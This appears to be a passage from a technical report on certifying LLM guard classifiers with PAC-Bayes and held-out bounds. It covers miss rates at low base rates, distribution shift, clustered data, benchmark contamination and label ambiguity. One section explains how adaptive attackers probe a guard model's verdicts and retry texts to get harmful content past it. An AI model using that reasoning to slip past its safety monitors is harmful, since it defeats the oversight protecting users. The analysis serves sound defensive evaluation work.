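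*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses conformal decision theory, which adjusts the system's caution as results come in. This method limits the average loss over a long run without assuming anything about where the cases come from. The system can still do badly for a while. The method also requires data on the outcomes of the system's decisions, which would be expensive if people had to label most of a guard model's traffic.

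### PAC-Bayes with abstention

The weighted union bound also covers a fine-tuned adapter that abstains, without held-out labels. Suppose the operator lists $K$ possible thresholds in advance and chooses one after training. If the classifier answers $n_\lambda$ of the training examples at threshold $\lambda$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, whenever its true selective risk $R_\lambda$ exceeds the measured one,

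$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_\lambda\,\|\,R_\lambda\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln K+\ln\frac1\beta}{n_\lambda}.$$

Choosing among 32 abstention thresholds adds only 5 bits to the code. But abstaining also shrinks the sample, because only answered examples count. Suppose the 115-bit LoRA-GT adapter answered half of its cases with an error rate of 5.5 per cent, as ResponseGuard did. Its certificate would fall from 0.169 to 0.063 on BeaverTails, but only from 0.360 to 0.32 on Egida. On a sample as small as Egida, abstaining would improve the classifier much more than it would improve the certificate.

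*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) proposes a different PAC-Bayes method for language models in general. The method compares the model's probability for each token with that of a generic baseline, called a skeleton. The token's information lift is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Each lift is clipped to between 0 and 12, and the system answers only if the average over the answer is above a threshold. The paper reports that, on eight datasets, the system answered 77.0 per cent of cases with an error rate of 2 per cent. This was about 10 percentage points more cases than earlier methods answered.

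Their theorem certifies a bound on the average lift, not on that error rate. Lift depends on how confident the model is, not on whether it is right. The algorithm that sets the threshold doesn't use any labels showing which answers were correct. It takes the target error rate as an input but never uses it, so it would set the same threshold for a target of 2 per cent as for 20 per cent. A model that was always confidently wrong could have a high lift and pass with an error rate of 100 per cent.

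Akter and colleagues also argue that standard inequalities fail because token probabilities have heavy tails. That may be true of the raw lift, but the clipped lift is bounded, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The 77.0 per cent figure is best read as an experimental result. An operator could still use information lift as a confidence score and certify the threshold by testing it on labelled answers, as in selective classification.

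## When does a certificate fail to cover what happens in use?

A certificate puts an upper limit on the average error rate for texts from the same source as the certification sample, judged by that sample's labels. It may not cover live traffic, where harmful texts may be much rarer than in the sample and attackers may change what they send. The certificate can also be invalid from the start if the sample's examples weren't independent or the guard model had already trained on them.

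### Misses and false alarms

If 1 per cent of traffic is harmful, a guard model that flags nothing is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but it misses every harmful text. Let $\pi$ be the share of harmful texts, $M$ the miss rate among them and $F$ the false-alarm rate among harmless texts. Then

$$R=\pi M+(1-\pi)F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\frac R\pi.$$

When 1 per cent of cases are unsafe ($\pi=0.01$), a ceiling of 0.169 on the total error gives $M\le16.9$, which is no constraint because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. Even on BeaverTails, where 55.4 per cent of responses are unsafe, the same ceiling allows a miss rate of up to 30.5 per cent.

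The total error can also fall without any improvement in the model. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, untuned Llama Guard 3 missed 46.0 per cent of unsafe BeaverTails responses and flagged 4.0 per cent of safe ones, for a total error of about 27 per cent. If those two rates stayed the same but only 1 per cent of traffic were harmful, the total error would be 4.4 per cent. The model would still miss nearly half of the harmful texts, and its total error would be over four times the 1 per cent error of a classifier that flagged nothing.

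False alarms are the other problem at low base rates. Suppose a guard model misses 16 per cent of harmful responses and flags 16 per cent of harmless ones, and 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful. It catches 84 of the harmful responses but also flags 1,584 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twenty is correct.

An operator can use a held-out test to bound the error rates on harmful and harmless examples separately. Among examples with the same label, the number of errors made by a fixed classifier still has a binomial distribution, so the usual bounds apply to each group. If each bound is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of failure, both hold together with 95 per cent confidence.

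The number of harmful examples is usually the limiting factor. To certify a miss rate of at most 5 per cent, the operator needs 72 harmful examples if the model catches all of them. If it misses 3 per cent, the kl bound requires about 755. When harmful texts make up 1 per cent of traffic, finding 755 of them by random sampling means labelling about 75,500 texts. Labelling only the texts that the model flagged would take much less work, but that sample contains no misses. Sampling high-scoring texts at a higher rate and reweighting the results can help, but the operator still needs a large random sample of low-scoring texts, because these include the harmful texts that the model confidently classifies as safe.

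A bound computed from a ready-made collection of harmful texts is valid for that collection, but the harmful texts that users send may be harder or easier to recognise.

PAC-Bayes can also bound each error rate separately if the operator computes the empirical risk on one class and uses that class's size as $n$. Each bound still includes the full length of the adapter code. The table assumes the 115-bit LoRA-GT code and a training error of 15 per cent in both classes. Lamb and colleagues report only total error, so the actual error rate in each class is unknown.

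| Sample | Total error | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BeaverTails | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.163 |

On Egida, which has only about 270 harmful training examples, the certified upper bound on the guard model's miss rate for harmful responses is above 50%. A held-out test also gives a tighter bound here. Egida's test set has about 68 harmful examples, and if plain LoRA missed six of them, the kl bound on its miss rate would be 0.21, provided the adapter was fixed in advance.

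### One bound for all types of error

Separate bounds on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate can be loose when the operator cares about a combination of the two. They allow both rates to be at their worst at the same time, though a sample is very unlikely to be that misleading about both. *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound* (Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of outcomes at once.

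The user first divides all pairs of prediction and label into $k$ types. For a guard model there are four natural ones: harmful and caught, harmful and missed, harmless and allowed, harmless and flagged. Let $\hat r_j$ be the share of the sample in type $j$, and $r_j$ the true share. With probability at least $1-\beta$, for every posterior,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\hat r_j\ln\frac{\hat r_j}{r_j}\le B,\qquad B=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{\xi_k(n)}{\beta}}{n}.$$

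The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two distributions over $k$ outcomes, where the ordinary binary-kl bound has only "right" and "wrong". The proof follows the earlier one with multinomial probabilities in place of binomial ones. For four types, and ignoring a factor very close to 1,

$$\xi_4(n)=\sqrt\pi\left(\frac n2\right)^{3/2}+4n+6\sqrt{\frac{\pi n}{2}}+4.$$

With 792 examples, $\ln(\xi_4(n)/\beta)$ is 12.8 nats, compared with 6.7 for the total error alone. The extra detail therefore increases the penalty in the bound by about as much as nine more bits of adapter code would.

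To get the miss rate out of this bound, we can split the divergence into three parts:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)+\hat\pi\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat M\,\|\,M)+(1-\hat\pi)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat F\,\|\,F)\le B.$$

None of the parts is negative, so $\mathrm{kl}(\hat M\|M)\le B/\hat\pi$. In the Egida example this gives a miss rate of at most 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.53 from a separate bound. But $B$ limits the sum of the three parts, so a very high miss rate leaves less room for a high false-alarm rate. The joint bound limits the total error to 0.37, whereas the two separate bounds would allow 0.46 if both rates were at their limits.

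The joint bound holds simultaneously for every weighting of the errors. An operator can decide after certification that a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, change the figure to fifty next year, and have a valid bound each time. With a standard bound on a weighted loss, the operator would have to fix the weights in advance or use a union bound over a list of them.

The joint bound is tighter than a union of separate bounds on some data and looser on other data. Adams and colleagues compared the sets of error rates that each method allows, for two image-classification tasks with three types of outcome. The set from the joint bound was about 11 per cent smaller on handwritten digits and 6 per cent larger on photographs of skin lesions. The improvement is therefore modest, and the main reason to use the joint bound is that it lets users change the weights.

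Bounds on $M$ and $F$ also hold in more settings than a bound on total error. If the share of harmful texts changes but the texts within each class still come from the same source, both bounds remain valid, and the operator can use them to bound the total error for the new share. In practice, the texts within each class usually change too.

### One generator, one stream of prompts

Lamb and colleagues state that a new system prompt, new sampling settings or a different mix of user prompts creates a new distribution, as a new chatbot does, and that their certificate doesn't carry over. The BeaverTails certificate applies to answers by Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023 that hardly anyone would deploy today.

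Filtering the data changes the source too. On Egida and Aegis, Lamb and colleagues dropped prompts longer than 5,000 characters and responses longer than 10,000. This removed only 12 of Egida's 1,000 examples, but neither certificate now covers very long texts, which an attacker could send.

Egida contains responses from ten chatbots, and the certificate covers the guard model's error on the mixture. If each chatbot supplied a tenth of the responses, the guard model could misjudge every response from one of them and still have a mixture error of 10 per cent. Egida's certificates are 0.36 and above, so they give no formal guarantee to an operator who runs only one of the ten chatbots.

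A small change in the traffic can raise the error rate only by a limited amount. If a share $\gamma$ of the traffic comes from a new source and the rest is unchanged, the error rate is at most $(1-\gamma)R+\gamma$. The BeaverTails certificate gives $R\le0.169$, so this limit is 0.252 when a tenth of the traffic is new. If no text becomes more than $w$ times as common as it was, the error rate is at most $wR$, which for BeaverTails gives a limit of 0.338 at $w=2$ and above 1 at $w=6$. The operator rarely knows $w$, and $w$ is infinite if users start sending texts that could not have occurred before.

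The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* comes close to directly testing a change of generator. The Qwen Team had newer reasoning models answer prompts from the BeaverTails test set, then labelled the reasoning and answers by hand. The table compares F1 scores on this set with those on the original BeaverTails responses.

| Guard model | Original responses | Reasoning models' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 84.4 | 71.4 |
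| Llama Guard 4 12B | 68.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.9 | 72.0 |

WildGuard lost 13 points and Llama Guard 3 gained 4, so a score on one generator is a poor guide to the score on another. The change of generator may not explain the whole difference, because the annotators also changed and F1 depends on the share of unsafe texts. Each of the six models scored 16 to 26 points lower on SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from some of the same researchers, though the same reservations apply. Hu's results for topics outside the models' documentation suggest the same conclusion.

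To certify a fixed adapter for a new source, the operator needs only labels for a sample from that source and one pass of the guard model over it. Because the adapter wasn't trained on this sample, the bound for a classifier fixed in advance applies, and that bound doesn't include the adapter's code length. With 500 new labels and an error rate of 16 per cent, the certificate would be 0.20. Including the 115-bit code again would needlessly raise it to 0.43.

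### Attackers who adapt

The theory allows an operator to certify a guard model on attacks. The examples must be independent draws from one source, but that source can consist entirely of jailbreaks, as Egida does. The certificate then bounds the error rate on further jailbreaks from the same source.

An attacker who can observe the guard model's verdicts can try different texts, keep the ones that get through, and send more like them. The distribution of attacks then depends on the classifier, whereas the proof assumes a distribution fixed before the sample was drawn. Any classifier with a risk above zero makes some mistakes, and an attacker who finds one can repeat it. The error rate on that attacker's traffic is then 100 per cent, which doesn't contradict a certificate of 0.169 or even 0.001.

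An attacker who never adapts can still get a harmful text past the guard model by trying repeatedly. Suppose the model misses 16 per cent of harmful texts and the attacker sends ten independent attempts from the certified source. The chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.84^{10}$, or about 83 per cent. To cover this, the operator would have to certify the probability of at least one miss per attacker instead of the probability of a miss per text, and each labelled example would have to be one attacker's whole series of attempts.

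Collecting new attacks and recertifying helps only until attackers change their methods again. A certificate for last month's attacks is still evidence that the guard model can handle known techniques, but it doesn't bound what a determined attacker can achieve.

### Examples that come in groups

BeaverTails has about 20 rows for each of its 16,851 prompts. Errors on rows with the same prompt tend to occur together, because a prompt that makes one row hard for the guard model to classify will probably make others hard too. The sample therefore contains less information than the same number of independent rows.

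Survey statisticians measure this loss with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if errors within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For groups of equal size $g$, the effective number of examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}.$$

With $g=19.8$, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of training examples from 300,567 to about 104,000, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to about 45,000. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with LoRA-GT, the certificate would rise from 0.169 to roughly 0.176 with a correlation of 0.1, or 0.184 with 0.3. These are estimates, because the formula concerns the variance of an average and the PAC-Bayes proof doesn't use it.

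If the prompts are independent, the operator can get a valid certificate by averaging the loss over all rows with the same prompt and treating each average as one data point. Each average lies between 0 and 1, so the bound applies with the number of prompts as $n$. This is the pessimistic count used earlier, and it again gives a certificate of about 0.20 if the average error per prompt is close to the average per row. The certificate covers the average error on a new prompt, which is probably what the operator wants to know.

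Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite another approach, "chromatic" PAC-Bayes bounds for data that aren't i.i.d. This approach sorts the rows into sets so that no two rows in a set depend on each other, for instance by putting at most one answer to each question in a set. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the number of sets. If every question has 20 answers, the effective size equals the number of questions, but a single question with 200 answers would require 200 sets.

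A 115-bit adapter can't memorise 16,851 questions, but a large LoRA adapter could memorise them. A test set containing the same questions wouldn't reveal this.

Held-out tests need independent examples just as much. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 conversations from 50 users and finds an error rate of 10 per cent. If the conversations are independent, the kl bound is 0.125. If each user keeps asking for the same thing, so that the classifier is either right on all of that user's conversations or wrong on all of them, there are effectively only 50 examples and the bound is 0.234. Sampling one conversation from each of many users avoids the problem.

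### Benchmarks in the training data

The prior, and therefore the backbone, must not depend on the certification sample. Lamb and colleagues stress that it may depend on other data from the same source, so a guard model may have been trained on millions of similar conversations, as long as none of them are in the certification sample. They note that their four benchmarks are standard evaluation sets for these models, and that they aren't aware of the models' makers training on them.

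The assumption that Qwen3Guard was not trained on the certification data is reasonable but hard to check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the team generated and labelled much of its training data but does not identify the human-annotated part. The team evaluated Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and OpenAI Moderation, so it had good reason to keep those test sets out of training. It had less reason to avoid the large public training splits of BeaverTails and Aegis, which Lamb and colleagues use for certification.

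If a backbone had already seen 30 per cent of the certification sample and classified all of those examples correctly, an overall training error of 16 per cent would mean an error rate of 22.9 per cent on fresh examples, well above a certified bound of 16.9 per cent. Testing the model on examples the backbone had not seen would reveal the higher error rate. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had a training error of about 16.0 per cent and a test error of 16.2 per cent on BeaverTails, so memorised labels could be making the result look better only if the model had seen both splits to a similar extent.

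The Aegis results are less clear, because memorisation could also explain the smallest Qwen3Guard's gap of 3.5 points between training and test error. Differences between the splits remain the more likely explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter version presumably had similar training data, and the same calculation gives it a training error of about 15.7 per cent, higher than its test error of 13.9 per cent.

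Llama Guard 3 is unlikely to have memorised BeaverTails' labels, because it missed 46 per cent of the dataset's unsafe responses before fine-tuning.

The risk seems greatest for Nemotron 4B on Aegis 2.0, because NVIDIA made both the model and the dataset, which its researchers built for training guard models. In the Qwen Team's comparison, NVIDIA's NemoGuard had the highest F1 score on Aegis 2.0 prompts, at 86.8, but scored 75.2 on HarmBench prompts, where Llama Guard 3 scored 99.0. These scores are consistent with NemoGuard having been trained on Aegis, but they don't prove it, and NemoGuard isn't the model Lamb and colleagues certified. If NVIDIA trained Nemotron 4B on the Aegis sample, the model's certificate on Aegis 2.0 is invalid.

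An operator who labels their own recent traffic mostly avoids contamination, because a backbone released before the texts were written can't have trained on them. Contamination is mainly a reason to be cautious about the published benchmark results.

### What the labels measure

Lamb and colleagues assume that a fixed function assigns the correct label to every text. BeaverTails violates this assumption, since different crowdworkers often gave the same question-answer pair different labels. The bound still holds, because its proof only requires the text-label pairs to be drawn independently. But it then bounds how often the classifier disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator.

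If annotators make random slips, the certificate is too pessimistic about the classifier. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, whatever the text. A classifier with a true error rate $R$ then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)R.$$

The BeaverTails disagreement rate of 18.3 per cent would correspond to $\eta\approx0.10$, and a certificate of 0.169 against the noisy labels would mean a true error rate of at most about 8.4 per cent. Annotators probably don't err at random, though, and any mistake that the guard model learns from them counts as a correct verdict in the certificate.

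The policy may also have no single correct reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that OpenAI wrote for a model judging political bias. The rubric's key terms include "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. Safety policies have similar terms. The Qwen Team dealt with this by training one model that leaned towards "safe" and another that leaned towards "unsafe", and labelling a text "controversial" when the two disagreed. An operator who needs a yes-or-no verdict still has to decide what to do with those texts.

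If an operator's reading of the policy differs from the annotators' on a share $d$ of texts, the classifier's error rate is at most $d$ higher under the operator's reading than under the annotators'. With a certificate of 0.169 and $d=0.10$, the upper bound on the error rate under the operator's reading is 0.269. More labels from the same annotators reduce the certificate's 0.169 but not $d$.

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies the case where a language model supplies the labels and nobody can tell which reading of its instructions it follows. Suppose the model is told to mark comments as toxic or safe, with no mention of sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. The same model gets the same instruction whichever reading the operator intended, so its labels can't show which one that was.

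The central result is a lower limit on error. In this framework, a label is admissible for a text if the model gives it a probability of at least $\tau$, say 0.20. Let $D$ be the share of texts with two or more admissible labels. We can construct two candidate policies that disagree only on those texts. Any verdict on one of these texts is wrong under at least one policy, so a classifier's error rates under the two policies add up to at least $D$, and the larger one is at least $D/2$. The labels are equally likely under both policies, so this limit holds however many labels the classifier learns from.

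Measuring $D$ requires no human labels. With $N$ texts and an observed share $\hat D$, Hoeffding's inequality certifies, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the worst-case error is at least

$$\frac12\left(\hat D-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right).$$

Anahtarci tested this on a moderation task with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Of 100 texts, 29 had two admissible labels at $\tau=0.20$, which gives a lower limit of 0.0838 on the worst-case error with 90 per cent confidence. Two control tasks with exact rules gave a limit of zero, as they should. Paraphrasing the moderation prompt also gave zero, because the model then put nearly all its probability on one label. The paraphrase did not make the task clearer, so the limit depends heavily on how the model responds to the wording.

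The method therefore measures the model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with disagreement about the policy. Anahtarci also wrote two plausible readings of the moderation policy and compared them with the model's admissible labels. The match was not close enough for the lower limit to apply to those readings. An operator can't simply add 0.0838 to a guard model's certificate. The limit also disappears if the labels do depend on the intended reading, for instance because the operator tells annotators how to treat sarcasm. Writing a clearer rule for such cases is likely to help more than buying extra labels.

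### Guarantees over regions instead of averages

A different kind of certificate guarantees correct verdicts for every point in a region, regardless of how often each point occurs. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this for classifiers of harmful text. Small changes to an image form a natural region, but sentences have no obvious equivalent, so the researchers defined regions in the classifier's last hidden layer, where each text is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers.

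Their classifiers turn this vector into a score $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and always increases. Suppose a box around the vectors of known harmful texts allows coordinate $i$ to range from $l_i$ to $u_i$. The lowest score in the box is $\sigma(z_{\min})$, with

$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_{i=1}^d\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i).$$

If this score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The check is exact and takes a single pass over the coordinates.

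Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on Aegis 2.0, then built boxes from 10,000 harmful texts in ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset. Every box arrangement failed for every classifier, whether it used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters. Some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains a misclassified text must fail, so running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have been enough to show the problem. Failures could also come from points that no text produces, because boxes in thousands of dimensions contain a lot of empty space.

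They also fitted mixtures of Gaussian distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated the share of each mixture above the classifier's best threshold. This was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. These figures are less certain than the word "certificate" suggests, because they have no confidence level and depend on how well the Gaussians fit. BERT caught 86 per cent of 100 separate harmful texts at the same threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the calculated 55 per cent. Llama's threshold was the lowest score among its 100 harmful test texts. If those texts were typical, Llama should miss about 1 per cent of new ones, rather than the 20 per cent implied by the fitted mixture.

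Successful region certificates would in principle help against adaptive attackers, because they cover every point in the region, however the attacker found it. But the proof covers only the final layer. It doesn't limit where the rest of the network maps a newly written harmful text, so an attacker only needs a text whose vector falls outside the region. A PAC-Bayes certificate covers the whole classifier, from text to verdict, but its guarantee holds only on average, for texts from one source.
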